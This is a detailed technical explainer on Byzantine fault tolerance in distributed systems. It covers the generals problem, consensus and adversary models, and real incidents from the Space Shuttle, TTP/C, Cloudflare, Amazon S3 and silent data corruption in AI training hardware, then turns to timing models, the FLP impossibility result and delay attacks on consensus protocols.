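# Byzantine Faults: Building Distributed Systems That Survive Arbitrarily Misbehaving Components

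## What a Byzantine fault is

A Byzantine fault is a fault in which a component of a distributed system may behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages to different recipients. A distributed system is a set of components, either computers or programs, that do a job together by exchanging messages, such as the flight computers of an aircraft or several copies of a database in different cities. Engineers build such systems partly so that the job continues when a component breaks. It is fairly easy to plan for a component that goes silent. A component that keeps sending messages, but different ones to different peers, is much harder to plan for, because every working component can respond sensibly to what it received and the system can still fail.

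*SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) gives an early example involving three clocks. It describes the design of an aircraft computer in which several processors ran the same tasks and voted on the results, which required their clocks to stay within about 50 microseconds of one another. Free-running clocks will not reliably do that over a ten-hour flight, so the processors had to reset them from time to time. Under the traditional rule, each clock read all three and set itself to the middle value. If one clock is bad, the middle value either belongs to a good clock or lies between two good ones, so the rule looks safe.

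Suppose clock C is faulty and A runs slightly faster than B, so A ticks just before B. C emits a degraded pulse, which A's detector registers just before A's tick and B's detector registers just after B's. A therefore gets the order C, A, B, while B gets A, B, C. Each good clock is in the middle of the order it detects, so it makes no correction. If this continues, the two good clocks drift apart until the system fails. Both followed the rule, but the argument for it assumed that they would read the same value for C.

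Equivocation means sending different recipients conflicting messages about the same matter, and it causes most of the difficulty in handling Byzantine faults.

### From crashes to arbitrary behaviour

*Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) defines a component as faulty once its behaviour no longer matches its specification. This definition doesn't say what a faulty component does instead, so a designer has to make an assumption about it. *The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) orders the usual assumptions so that each one allows all the faulty behaviour allowed by the one before it, and more.

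The crash fault is at the bottom of the ranking. The component stops permanently and neither sends nor receives anything more. It can crash partway through sending a message to all its peers, so that only some of them receive it. Schneider also works with a milder relative, the fail-stop fault, in which the component first enters a state that lets the others detect the failure. After a plain crash, the others can observe only that messages have stopped arriving, which a slow network can also cause.

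A component with an omission fault keeps running its program without detecting the fault, but any message to or from it may be lost. Unlike a crashed component, it can therefore respond to one peer but not another, or stop responding and later resume.

On both of these rungs, whatever does arrive came from a program that was following its instructions. A receiver may know too little, but nobody has fed it anything false. The Byzantine fault takes that assurance away. A Byzantine component may invent values, misreport what others sent, equivocate, or follow the protocol perfectly for a month and deviate at the worst possible moment. It may also simply stop. Because the ladder is cumulative, a protocol that survives f Byzantine components survives f crashed ones as well. (Abraham puts one more rung below the crash, passive corruption, where a component does all its work correctly but leaks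 what it learns. That is a problem for secrecy and leaves agreement untouched.)

### The generals problem

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) gave the standard statement of the difficulty as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Several divisions of an army, each under its own general, surround a city. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and some of the generals may be traitors. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and a small number of traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one.

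A single traitor can split the loyal generals if every general sends his opinion to all the others and follows the majority. For example, two of five generals favour attack, two favour retreat and the fifth is a traitor. The traitor sends "attack" to the first pair and "retreat" to the second. Each pair then counts a three-to-two majority for its own preference, so two loyal generals attack while the other two retreat.

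The problem was that four loyal generals applied one rule to two different lists of votes, not that the traitor had too much influence over the vote. When all the generals count the same votes, a few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and in that case, as Lamport and colleagues point out, neither plan is a bad one. The loyal generals therefore need the same list before they count, so a general cannot just use the vote a colleague sent him. He has to compare it with what the others say they received. This creates a second problem, because a traitor among those others can misreport a loyal general's vote.

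Both holes concern a single value from a single sender, so the problem shrinks to one commander who sends an order to the remaining n − 1 generals, his lieutenants. A solution must meet two conditions:

- **IC1.** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2.** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

IC stands for "interactive consistency". IC2 rules out the damage from misreporting. When the commander is loyal, IC2 also implies IC1, so IC1 adds a requirement only when the commander is a traitor. In that case, the loyal lieutenants can obey any order as long as they all obey the same one. To settle the original question, each general takes a turn as commander and sends the order "use this as my vote". All loyal generals then hold the same list of votes, so they can safely take a majority vote. They don't need to identify the traitors,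 as Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) had already pointed out in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Without signatures, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal.

In a computer, the commander is whatever supplies an input, such as a sensor or a clock, and the lieutenants are the processors that use it. Processors can get different values even when they all read the input from the same wire. A faulty unit can put a marginal signal on the wire, which one processor reads as 0 and another as 1. Two processors can also get different values from a working clock if they read it while it is advancing. Lamport and colleagues conclude that the processors have to exchange the values they read, however the input is wired.

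The two conditions can hold even when the input is wrong, as when a broken altimeter reports the same wrong height to every processor. The remedy is to use several altimeters, but the processors still have to agree on what each one reported.

### Consensus and replicated services

The generals' original problem, in which each has an opinion and all must settle on one plan, is an instance of consensus. Each component starts with a proposal, and all correct components (those that follow their specification throughout) must decide the same acceptable value. A rule called validity defines which values are acceptable. Without it, a protocol that always decides "retreat" would achieve agreement but be useless. One common version says that if all correct components propose the same value, they must decide that value. A stricter one allows only values that some correct component proposed. IC2 is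 the validity condition in the one-commander problem.

A protocol's guarantees divide into safety and liveness. Safety means the system never makes a wrong decision, such as two correct components deciding differently. Liveness means the system eventually decides something. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A system can be safe by never deciding, or live by having every component immediately decide on its own proposal.

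The main use of consensus is to run a service on several machines as though it were on one. Schneider's tutorial describes the method, state machine replication. Each machine holds a replica, a full copy of the service. All replicas start in the same state and execute the same requests in the same order. Because the program is deterministic, all correct replicas give the same answers, so a client can compare the answers and disregard one that differs. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), safety means that the replicated service behaves like a single computer executing one operation at a time, and liveness means that clients eventually get their replies.

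Schneider splits the coordination into two requirements: every correct replica receives every request, and all correct replicas process the requests in the same relative order. A protocol that satisfies IC1 and IC2 meets the first requirement, with the client or one of the replicas as commander. The second requirement matters because order can change the result. If a bank account is empty, a withdrawal fails if it is processed before a deposit but succeeds if it is processed after, so two correct replicas that used different orders would disagree about the balance from then on. Replicas can prevent this by running consensus repeatedly to choose the first request, then the second, and so on.

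Determinism constrains how the service can be written. Schneider gives the example of a controller that adjusts an actuator according to a sensor. If each replica read the sensor in its own loop, its output would depend on how fast the loop ran, and correct replicas would diverge. Instead, a separate client reads the sensor and submits the value as a request, so that all replicas compute from the same value.

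### What the adversary can do

In proofs about Byzantine faults, a single adversary controls all the faulty components. A protocol is correct if it works against every strategy available to the adversary, so its correctness depends a good deal on what the model allows the adversary to do.

The first limit is that the adversary controls at most f of the n components. Schneider counts the faults over "some interval of interest", such as one flight. If more than f components fail in that time, the system may keep working, but the proof no longer applies.

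Within that limit, the faulty components can coordinate completely, sharing everything they know and timing their messages together. Castro and Liskov also let their adversary delay messages and slow down correct replicas, but not indefinitely.

Most models assume that the adversary cannot forge a correct component's digital signature. It can sign anything on behalf of the components it controls, and Lamport and colleagues even allow faulty components to forge one another's signatures. This restriction assumes that the adversary has too little computing power to break the cryptography. Some protocols do not need that assumption and withstand an adversary with unlimited computing power. Abraham notes that these protocols stay secure indefinitely, whereas cryptographic ones need stronger parameters as computation gets cheaper.

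Adversaries also differ in when they choose which components to control. A static adversary chooses before the run begins, and an adaptive one chooses during the run, using what it has learned. The difference doesn't matter for a deterministic protocol, because an adversary that can work out the whole run in advance gains nothing by waiting. It can be decisive when the protocol makes random choices. Suppose a protocol with a thousand components sends fewer messages by letting a randomly drawn committee of twenty decide. A static adversary that controls a hundred components will probably control only a couple of committee members, but an adaptive one can wait for the draw and then take over the committee. A mobile adversary can release one component and seize another, as long as it never holds more than f at a time.

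### Accident as well as malice

Byzantine faults can occur without malice, although terms like "traitor" and "adversary" make the subject sound like a branch of security. Clock C in the opening example had no intentions. Wensley and colleagues assumed the worst behaviour, even where it "may seem unrealistically malicious", because they could not allow a system failure from any condition whose probability they could not quantify. Nobody can estimate the probability of everything a broken circuit might do, but a design that survives the worst case doesn't require those estimates. Castro and Liskov, writing about internet services, name software errors alongside attacks as causes of arbitrary behaviour.

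The cause of a fault affects how strong the signatures must be. For random malfunction, Lamport and colleagues offer a scheme in which signing takes one multiplication. Messages are positive integers below P, a power of two. Each component holds a random odd number K below P and signs message M by computing M × K mod P. A receiver checks the signature by multiplying it by the inverse of K modulo P and seeing whether the result is M. A malfunctioning component that does not have K in its memory has about one chance in P of producing the right signature. The scheme is worthless against an attacker, since anyone who holds the inverse to check signatures can compute K from it and forge them. A broken circuit is very unlikely to do that by chance. In a later note on the 1980 paper, Lamport complains that most people missed this distinction. They rejected the algorithms with signatures because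 real cryptography required a lot of computation, and used more processors than they needed.

### Where the name comes from

The clock problem came out of a project to design an aircraft computer. In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by flying with much smaller stability margins. On existing aircraft the crew could take over from a failed computer or do without it, but the new ones would need computers making constant corrections to fly safely. NASA funded a group at the research institute SRI International to design a computer reliable enough for this. The group called it SIFT, for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance. In a note on the SIFT paper, Lamport writes that the project was perhaps most notable for producing the generals problem.

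Engineers had generally assumed, wrongly, that a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty processor. The SRI group had formulated the underlying problem before Lamport joined, though he had encountered such faults independently. According to Lamport, Robert Shostak found the solution for four processors and the general impossibility proof, Marshall Pease extended the solution to any number of faults, and he himself contributed the version with signatures. The 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues presented these results under the name "interactive consistency".

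Lamport introduced the generals two years later to publicize the problem. He thought that the dining philosophers, a well-known puzzle about processes competing for resources, had received more attention than it deserved because it came with a story, and he wanted a story for a problem he considered more important. As he recalls in a note on the 1982 paper, he first made the generals Albanian, because Albania was then a closed country and he expected no Albanian readers to object. His colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that there were Albanians elsewhere and that Albania might not stay closed, so Lamport made the generals Byzantine. The published paper still mentions Albanian generals in an impossibility proof.

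Anyone building or judging a system that survives such faults must decide, in roughly this order, which faults to plan for, what to assume about message delays, how many components to use, which agreement protocol to run, how to keep components from failing together, how to repair those that break, and how to test the result. The same decisions arise when some components are AI models, although people dispute whether "Byzantine" accurately describes such models and whether voting among them helps.

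## Deciding whether arbitrary faults must be planned for

Surviving Byzantine faults takes more machines and messages than surviving crashes. Designers who expect no attackers may still need to consider these faults, because hardware can accidentally send conflicting information to different components, usually for mundane physical reasons. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, the Honeywell engineer Driscoll defines a Byzantine fault without reference to intent, as any fault that "presents different symptoms to different observers". A Byzantine failure occurs when such a fault prevents the system from reaching agreement.

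### A cracked diode in the Space Shuttle

Four general-purpose computers controlled the Space Shuttle as a redundant set, and all four were supposed to work from the same data. They communicated with much of the vehicle through units called multiplexer/demultiplexers, each of which sent its messages to all four computers over a shared data bus. On 13 May 2008, while crews were fueling the shuttle Discovery for mission STS-124, a diode in one of these units had a crack all the way through it, across the path of the current.

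NASA's *System Agreement Failures* explains that the crack had turned the diode into a capacitor, which is two conductors with a gap between them. The unit kept transmitting, but some bits in its messages came out too small. The smallest bit a receiver can detect depends on manufacturing variation, temperature and supply voltage, so four healthy receivers will have four slightly different limits. Driscoll calls such a marginal signal a logical "1/2".

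At 12:12 GMT computer 4, which apparently had the least sensitive receiver, began to miss bits that the other three could still detect. Its data no longer matched theirs, which made a 3-1 split, and the redundancy software voted it out. The crack kept widening, and three seconds later computer 2 began to miss bits as well. Computer 2 had not received the same set of messages as computer 4, so it now disagreed with all the others and the split became 2-1-1. Bergin (2008), in *STS-124*, reports that engineers then powered down computers 2 and 4 and read a status register in the suspect unit, at which point computer 3 fell out of step with computer 1. That completed a 1-1-1-1 split, even though all four computers and the links between them were healthy.

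The fault did little harm because the Shuttle was on the ground. Engineers stopped work, powered down the vehicle, replaced the unit and spent several days retesting. NASA records a clean countdown and an on-time launch on 31 May. In flight, the same fault could have been a disaster, and Driscoll thinks switching by hand to the Shuttle's dissimilar backup would probably not have helped.

Four computers were enough to handle this fault. By the two-thirds rule of Lamport and colleagues, four computers can reach agreement even when one of them is faulty, and here the fault was outside them. In the generals problem, the broken unit corresponds to a treacherous commander and the computers to four loyal lieutenants, who needed only to act alike. If each computer had forwarded its copy of every message to the other three before using it, all four would have held the same four copies. Any fixed rule,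 such as "take the majority value, or discard the message if there is no majority", would then have given them the same result.

The Shuttle's developers had foreseen that an input error might affect only some of the computers. They called this a "non-universal I/O error" and wrote special handling for it. But that handling treated a computer's disagreement as a sign that the computer was faulty, when a faulty sender could equally well have caused it. Driscoll calls this kind of voting-out logic a "murder mechanism", because one fault elsewhere can make it remove healthy computers one after another. He considers it safer for a unit to shut down only itself, as in the Boeing 777's self-checking pairs. Retrying would not have helped the Shuttle either, because the sending unit was repeating its bad messages 25 times a second.

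A similar split had occurred in a laboratory roughly a quarter of a century earlier, after a technician fitted the wrong terminating resistors to the end of a Shuttle data bus. Correct resistors absorb a signal when it reaches the end of the wire, but these reflected it. The reflections set up a standing wave, so the signal swung widely at some points on the bus and hardly moved at others. Two of the four computers happened to be attached where it swung widely and two where it hardly moved, which caused a 2-2 split that no majority vote can resolve.

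### Messages that are slightly mistimed

Timing can cause receivers to disagree, just as voltage can. TTP/C is a data bus developed for "by-wire" cars, in which electronic signals replace mechanical linkages, and its low price also led to its use in aerospace. Each node transmits in its own time slot. The protocol includes a membership service that maintains a common view of which nodes are working, so application software doesn't have to.

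In *Heavy-ion Fault Injection in the Time-triggered Communication Protocol*, Sivencrona, Johannessen and colleagues (2003) bombarded one node with heavy ions in clusters of four and five nodes. They found that arbitrary faults in that node could endanger correctly working nodes and even the whole cluster. According to NASA, the usual cause was a bit flip in the registers that keep the node's time, which made the node transmit slightly too early or too late.

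Engineers call this a slightly-off-specification fault, meaning that the output is so close to the limit of what the specification permits that some correct receivers accept it and others reject it. If a message came slightly early, nodes whose clocks ran a little fast accepted it and nodes whose clocks ran a little slow rejected it, though all of these clocks were within tolerance. The membership service then blocked communication between the nodes that had accepted the message and those that had rejected it, which split the cluster into two cliques. TTP/C's clock synchronization was designed to be Byzantine-tolerant and could have tolerated the timing error by itself, but it depended on the membership service and failed with it.

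As a defence, the protocol had each node check before transmitting whether it was in the minority clique, and stop if it was. This works when the fault is brief. When the faulty node was in the majority, or rejoined after stopping, it could keep dividing the remaining nodes, and in several tests it did so until the system failed. Experimenters recorded only a few system failures in many thousands of runs, and because they deliberately irradiated the chip, the tests don't measure how often such failures would happen on the road. They do show that a random bit flip in one node can make a cluster of otherwise healthy nodes fail. Later TTP/C controllers added parity checks, and a central guardian can reduce the remaining risk, provided exhaustive testing shows that the guardian's own failures are detectable.

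### Two outages in data centres

Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, had an outage on 2 November 2020 that its engineers first described as Byzantine. Lianza and Snook, in *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, trace it to a network switch that kept some of its control protocols running but forwarded only part of the traffic. If the switch had failed completely, the servers in its rack would have moved all their traffic to a partner switch. Instead, each server lost some messages and had no sign that the switch was at fault.

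One of those servers belonged to a three-node cluster running etcd, a store for data that several machines must see consistently. etcd uses the Raft consensus protocol to elect a leader, which handles all writes. Node 1 could no longer reach the leader, node 3, but it could reach node 2, which could still reach node 3. So node 1 repeatedly called elections and voted for itself, while node 2 voted for node 3. Raft blocks writes during an election, so the store became read-only.

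The switch recovered after six minutes, but the outage lasted 6 hours and 33 minutes. Two database clusters that relied on etcd could not report that their primary databases were healthy, so the management software promoted replacements. A defect in that software then forced every replica to be rebuilt, which took hours for the large database that authenticated users. At times only 75% of requests to Cloudflare's API succeeded, and its dashboard ran up to 80 times slower than normal.

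In a postscript, Lianza and Snook report that distributed-systems specialists considered this an omission fault, in which messages are lost but none are false. The specialists were right about the remedy, because protocols can tolerate omissions without the overhead of Byzantine agreement. The confusion is understandable because the switch did present different symptoms to different observers, which meets Driscoll's definition, even though an omission fault is one level less severe in the hierarchy of fault models. An engineer who uses his definition to find trouble still has to ask whether any component could deliver false information.

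On 20 July 2008, Amazon's S3 storage service had an outage that Amazon Web Services' *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008) attributes to a handful of messages in which a single bit had changed. S3's servers used gossip, a method in which each server passes on information it receives from others, to track which servers had failed. The corrupted messages were still readable, but their information about the system was wrong. Servers that accepted the false information spread it further, much as corrupted status messages had spread and disabled the ARPANET in 1980. Soon many servers were spending almost all their time gossiping, and they had to finish before passing on customers' requests, so few requests got through.

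Errors began to climb at 8:40 a.m. Pacific time. Engineers eventually shut down all communication between the servers, cleared the system's state and restarted it, and service did not return to normal until 4:58 p.m. Amazon already used checksums, short values computed from data that no longer match if the data changes, to protect customers' files but not these internal messages. It began adding them to the messages afterwards.

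### Processors that compute wrong answers

A bit can also change inside a processor, before any checksum exists. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware computes a wrong result and gives no sign of an error. For decades, engineers mostly blamed radiation, which strikes at random. Facebook, now Meta, began investigating in 2018, and its *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reported that the characteristics of particular devices also cause corruption, and that this corruption is repeatable. VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors* describes a case in which a simple calculation wrongly returned 0 and rows went missing from a database. Google engineers published their own warning in 2021.

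Measured rates of silent data corruption are surprisingly high. Meta (2025) puts them at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older radiation-type errors. *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors*, published by Electronic Design, cites Alibaba's figure of 361 defective parts per million. The most detailed data come from Google. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data, with a range of 318 to 1,857 across eleven hardware platforms. They regard these figures as lower bounds because tests miss some bad chips. More manufacturing tests on recent generations have not materially reduced the rate.

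Defective chips also err repeatedly. In Google's tests, the median defective processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,200 hours. On one widely deployed server platform, tests before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines. Another 10% were found only through checks that programmers had built into critical services. Many large systems are designed on the assumption that broken hardware stops, but Mitra and colleagues say this no longer holds. Schneider had already warned in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984) that real processors do not simply halt when they fail.

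Training large AI models makes the problem worse because thousands of accelerators work in lockstep and combine their results at every step. If one of them computes a wrong but plausible number, the error spreads to the rest. In *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first models of that name, Google said it expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs), according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). That was 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions, by the count in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). These figures cover only corruption that interrupted training, and a corrupted run can also continue unnoticed for weeks.

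Zheng, Wang and colleagues describe in *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) how hard it was to pin down such a fault at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. The training error spiked in six of them, at varying steps, but not in the other four. A software bug would normally recur at the same point, so the engineers suspected hardware and eventually confirmed that a GPU was defective.

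The team studied 23 defective GPUs from the company's clusters. Error-correcting memory did not detect the corruption, and temperatures and clock speeds looked normal. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices, because many failed only on particular operations with particular input values. When engineers replayed the work that had triggered the alarm, some devices failed every time and others about once in a hundred million attempts. Even thorough testing of new hardware wouldn't catch all of these faults, since about 40% appeared around a year after deployment.

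Comparing results works. ByteDance makes its training deterministic, so healthy GPUs given the same input produce identical bits. After an alarm, it has two groups repeat the same step and compares short hashes of their results. Training can usually resume within an hour, and the method had dealt with 40 incidents by the time of the paper. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar replay with checksums from each device. Locating a bad machine had previously taken many hours. Google has since built some of the checking into its chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay unit in the Ironwood processor that picks vector operations at random and repeats them on different circuits in otherwise idle slots. These checks have found defective units that every other screening method missed.

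All these methods rely on determinism, as state machine replication does, but they use it to find and remove the faulty component instead of outvoting it. They also don't need a Byzantine agreement protocol, because a bad chip that sends the same wrong number to everyone has not equivocated, and a second computation is enough to expose it.

### The case for planning only for crashes

Most data centres run crash-tolerant protocols, and most of their operators know the risk. Lianza and Snook write that general-purpose cluster managers mostly use Raft or the older Paxos because these perform better and are easier to understand than Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols. They add that a simple protocol with a known, rare weakness is often safer than a complex one that is hard to implement correctly or debug. Their argument is strong, given that a software defect at their own company turned six minutes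 of switch trouble into a six-hour outage.

Raft needs three replicas to survive one crash, while Byzantine agreement without signatures needs four to survive one arbitrary fault, and the four must also exchange messages about what each of them received. Mitra and colleagues have as much reason as anyone to distrust hardware, yet they reject triple redundancy and Byzantine tolerance for ordinary data-centre chips because both use too much energy, time and chip area. They want faster diagnosis and better detection instead. Extra replicas also don't protect against a bug in software that all of them run.

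Checksums handle many of the remaining faults with little overhead. A receiver discards any message whose checksum doesn't match, so a corrupted message becomes a lost one, and a crash-tolerant protocol can cope with occasional losses. Checksums would have prevented the S3 outage of July 2008. A month earlier, a single S3 load balancer had intermittently corrupted data, and customers who verified their files with checksums detected the corruption (Miller, 2008, *Amazon S3 Issues*).

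Checksums would not have prevented the other failures. At Cloudflare, the messages that arrived were intact, and the missing ones caused the trouble. On the TTP/C bus, a message with correct contents could still have the wrong timing. In the Shuttle, a checksum could have shown computer 4 that its copy of a message was damaged, but not that three other computers had received a good one, and this difference made the computers disagree. The same is true of the computers on the badly terminated bus.

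Silent corruption can also get past checksums when it happens before the checksum is computed. If the leader of a Raft cluster runs on a defective chip, it can compute a wrong value, attach a valid checksum and replicate it to every follower, and the followers will store it. Checksums helped Google and ByteDance because their engineers computed the same result on separate devices and compared the checksums.

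### A test for choosing the fault model

Designers are poor judges of which faults "can't happen". Driscoll estimates that an engineer halfway through a forty-year career has spent less than 5,000 hours working hands-on with real systems. Safety-critical equipment typically has to fail less than once in 10 million to a billion hours. Going 5,000 hours without seeing a fault rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about six in 10,000 per hour, which is at least 6,000 times the allowed failure rate. The following questions rely less on experience.

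1. Could an intruder take over a component, or could someone who runs one gain by cheating? If so, plan for Byzantine faults. Accident rates are irrelevant here, because an attacker will choose the behaviour that does most harm.

2. If not, how many faults should the whole fleet expect? At Google's rate of one silently corrupting chip per thousand, a cluster of five single-chip machines has about a 0.5% chance of containing one. Someone who runs a single cluster might accept that. Someone who runs a thousand of them should expect about five to be affected, and needs at least to recompute important results on other machines and compare them.

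3. Where must several components act alike on information from one source? For each such place, suppose that the source sends a signal that is slightly too weak or slightly too late, so that half the receivers accept it. If they can notice the difference and reconcile it later, checksums and a crash-tolerant protocol will usually do. If they would shut one another out, as the Shuttle's computers did, they need to exchange what they received before acting on it.

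4. Can the system stop while people repair it? Amazon could switch S3 off for most of a day, at the price of angry customers. An aircraft that needs its computers to stay in the air cannot wait, so a split that an operator could repair on the ground has to be one that the computers survive by themselves.

The answers can differ between parts of a system. An aircraft designer may need Byzantine agreement on the sensor readings that control the wings but only a checksum on the maintenance log.

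## Choosing a timing assumption

After deciding which faults to plan for, a designer chooses what to assume about message delays. A component waiting for a message must either give up at some point or wait forever, and giving up is safe only if no correct component's message could still be on its way. If the assumption is wrong, an attacker who can slow the network may be able to break the system without taking over any of its components.

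### Three models of delay

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer set out the standard definitions in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988). In a synchronous system, messages arrive within a fixed time, Δ, which the designer knows and can build into the protocol. A similar bound limits how much faster one processor can run than another. In an asynchronous system, messages between correct components arrive eventually, but there is no upper bound on how long they take.

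Partial synchrony lies between synchrony and asynchrony and comes in two forms. In the first, a bound Δ on message delay holds from the start, but nobody knows its value. In the second, the designer knows Δ, but it holds only from some unknown moment called the global stabilization time (GST). Before GST, messages can be arbitrarily late or lost. Dwork and colleagues explain the difference as a game against an adversary. In the first form, the designer supplies the protocol before the adversary names Δ. In the second, the adversary names Δ, the designer supplies a protocol for it, and the adversary then picks GST.

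Messages only have to arrive on time for long enough after GST for the protocol to finish, not forever, which no real network could manage. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on consensus research, describes the GST form as the better model of real networks.

Guessing a generous Δ and treating any component that exceeds it as faulty is risky. If the guess is too low, every component may soon count as faulty, and a consensus protocol's guarantees don't cover what faulty components decide.

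### The impossibility theorem

Under asynchrony, a component cannot tell whether a silent peer has crashed or is merely slow. It may wait forever for a reply, or it may go ahead while the peer is alive and has acted on different information. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that in an asynchronous system where even one component may crash, every deterministic consensus protocol has some run in which it never decides.

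The theorem holds even though the other conditions are very favourable. The network delivers every message exactly once, faulty components fail only by stopping, and the components need to agree on only one bit. However, they have no clocks and cannot detect a crash.

The proof assumes that some protocol always decides and derives a contradiction. The system is undecided if both 0 and 1 are still possible outcomes, depending on the order in which messages arrive, and committed if only one is.

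Some starting state must be undecided. With three components, the inputs can be listed in a row of cases, 000, 001, 011, 111, where neighbours differ in only one component's input. Under the usual validity rule, the first case must end in 0 and the last in 1, so if every case were committed, two neighbours would be committed to different outcomes. But if the component whose input differs crashes before sending anything, the other two receive the same messages in both cases and must decide the same value, which is a contradiction.

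The next step is to show that the network can keep an undecided system undecided. Pick any message m that is waiting for a component p. The claim is that the network can deliver other messages first so that the system is still undecided after m arrives. Suppose it can't. Then m commits the system whenever it arrives. Since both outcomes are still possible, m must commit the system to 0 at some points and to 1 at others, and two points with opposite outcomes must be a single step apart. Call that step s. If m arrives before s, the outcome is 0, and if m arrives after s, the outcome is 1 (or the other way round).

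- If s happens at a component other than p, the order of m and s makes no difference to the resulting state. The same state would then be committed to both 0 and 1, which is impossible.
- If s happens at p, the order does matter, but only p knows it. Suppose p falls silent just before either step. The others must decide without p, because it may have crashed. But p may only be slow, and it can still take the steps in either order, one of which commits the system to 0 and the other to 1. Whatever the others decided, one of these orders contradicts it.

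The network can therefore keep the system undecided forever. It takes the components in turn and delivers each one's oldest waiting message, after first delivering any others needed to keep the system undecided. Every message arrives and every component keeps working, but no component ever decides. No component crashes in this run, but the possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision because the others must be ready to decide without p.

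The theorem shows that, without a timing assumption, no deterministic consensus protocol can guarantee termination in every run if a component may crash partway through. This applies to Byzantine faults too, since a Byzantine component may simply stop. The theorem still allows protocols that are always safe, or that decide in nearly every run. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always decides if a majority of components are working at the start and none of them crashes later. The three main ways around the theorem are to assume synchrony, to require progress only once the network delivers messages promptly, and to let the components make random choices.

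### Assuming a known bound

In a synchronous system, a component can infer something from not receiving a message. *Sync HotStuff*, by Abraham, Malkhi and colleagues, uses this in a protocol where one replica, the leader, signs and sends out proposals. A replica that receives a proposal forwards it to the others, votes for it and waits for 2Δ, where Δ is the maximum message delay. If no conflicting proposal signed by the leader arrives in that time, the replica commits the proposal, treating it as final.

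A wait of 2Δ is enough if the bound holds. The forwarded proposal reaches every correct replica within Δ, and after that none of them will vote for a conflicting proposal. Any correct replica that voted for one before then also forwarded it, and that copy reaches the waiting replica within another Δ.

Suppose Δ is 100 ms, so replicas wait 200 ms. Of the three replicas, A and B are correct and the leader is faulty. Two votes certify a proposal, so later leaders can build on it. An account holds enough money for only one payment, but the leader signs two conflicting proposals, X to pay Alice and Y to pay Bob.

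| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | A receives X, votes for it and forwards it to B. |
| 100 ms | X should have reached B by now, but this message will take 150 ms. |
| 120 ms | B receives Y from the leader, votes for it and forwards it to A. The leader also votes for Y, which certifies it. |
| 150 ms | X reaches B, which detects the equivocation and moves to replace the leader. |
| 200 ms | A has received no conflicting proposal, so it commits X. |
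| 210 ms | Y reaches A, 10 ms too late. |

The leader never votes for X, so Y is the only certified proposal. When B takes over as leader, it builds on Y and commits it. A has now paid Alice and B has paid Bob, although both followed the protocol and only one message was late. If that message had arrived within 100 ms, B would have known about X and would not have voted for Y.

An attacker who can delay messages for longer doesn't need a faulty replica. Suppose the leader is correct but the attacker holds up everything it sends. The leader receives no objection and commits its own proposal after 200 ms. The others have received nothing, so they eventually replace the leader and commit something else. Castro and Liskov describe a similar attack on earlier systems, in which the attacker delays correct replicas until the group expels them as unresponsive. They point out that delaying a correct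 replica is generally easier than taking it over.

Abraham and colleagues also give a version of their protocol that tolerates some slow replicas, even if different replicas are slow at different times. It stays safe as long as more than half of all replicas are both correct and prompt at every moment. The three replicas in the example don't meet that condition, because a faulty leader and one slow replica leave only one that is both. With five replicas, the same late message would be harmless. An attacker who can slow enough of the network can still break safety.

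### Requiring progress only eventually

In a partially synchronous protocol, a replica may use a timer to decide when to try a new leader, but never to decide whether to commit. It commits only when enough replicas have voted for the same proposal.

The same attack fails against a protocol with four replicas that needs three matching votes (the next section explains these numbers). The faulty leader sends X to A and C, sends Y to B, and votes for both. C's vote for X takes 150 ms to reach A. When A's timer runs out at 100 ms, A has only two votes for X, its own and the leader's, so it may request a new leader but cannot commit. Y also has two votes, and C won't supply a third because it has already voted for X. The attack delays the replicas, but they cannot commit both payments even if C's vote takes an hour.

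The replicas also need a rule that stops a new leader from overturning an earlier decision. In the protocols of Dwork and colleagues, components that accept a proposal lock its value, and a decision requires so many locks that no other value can later receive enough support. With signatures, all correct components decide within 4(n + 1) rounds after GST.

Dwork and colleagues also show that any protocol that solves consensus in the GST model must be safe under every pattern of delay. If some pattern of delay made two correct components decide differently, they would do so by some finite time. GST could come after that time, so the protocol would also fail in the GST model.

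An attacker who only delays messages can stop PBFT, Castro and Liskov's protocol, from making progress but cannot cause a wrong decision. PBFT guarantees progress as long as message delays don't grow faster than elapsed time indefinitely. *The Honey Badger of BFT Protocols* (Miller, Xia and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that breaks this condition. The attack assumes that one replica has crashed. Whenever a correct replica is leader, the attacker delays messages until the other replicas give up on that leader. When the crashed replica's turn comes, the attacker lets messages through quickly, but there is no working leader to use them. PBFT lengthens its timeout after each failed attempt, so the attacker has to impose longer and longer delays. When the researchers tried the attack on a small implementation of PBFT, the replicas kept requesting new leaders but never installed one.

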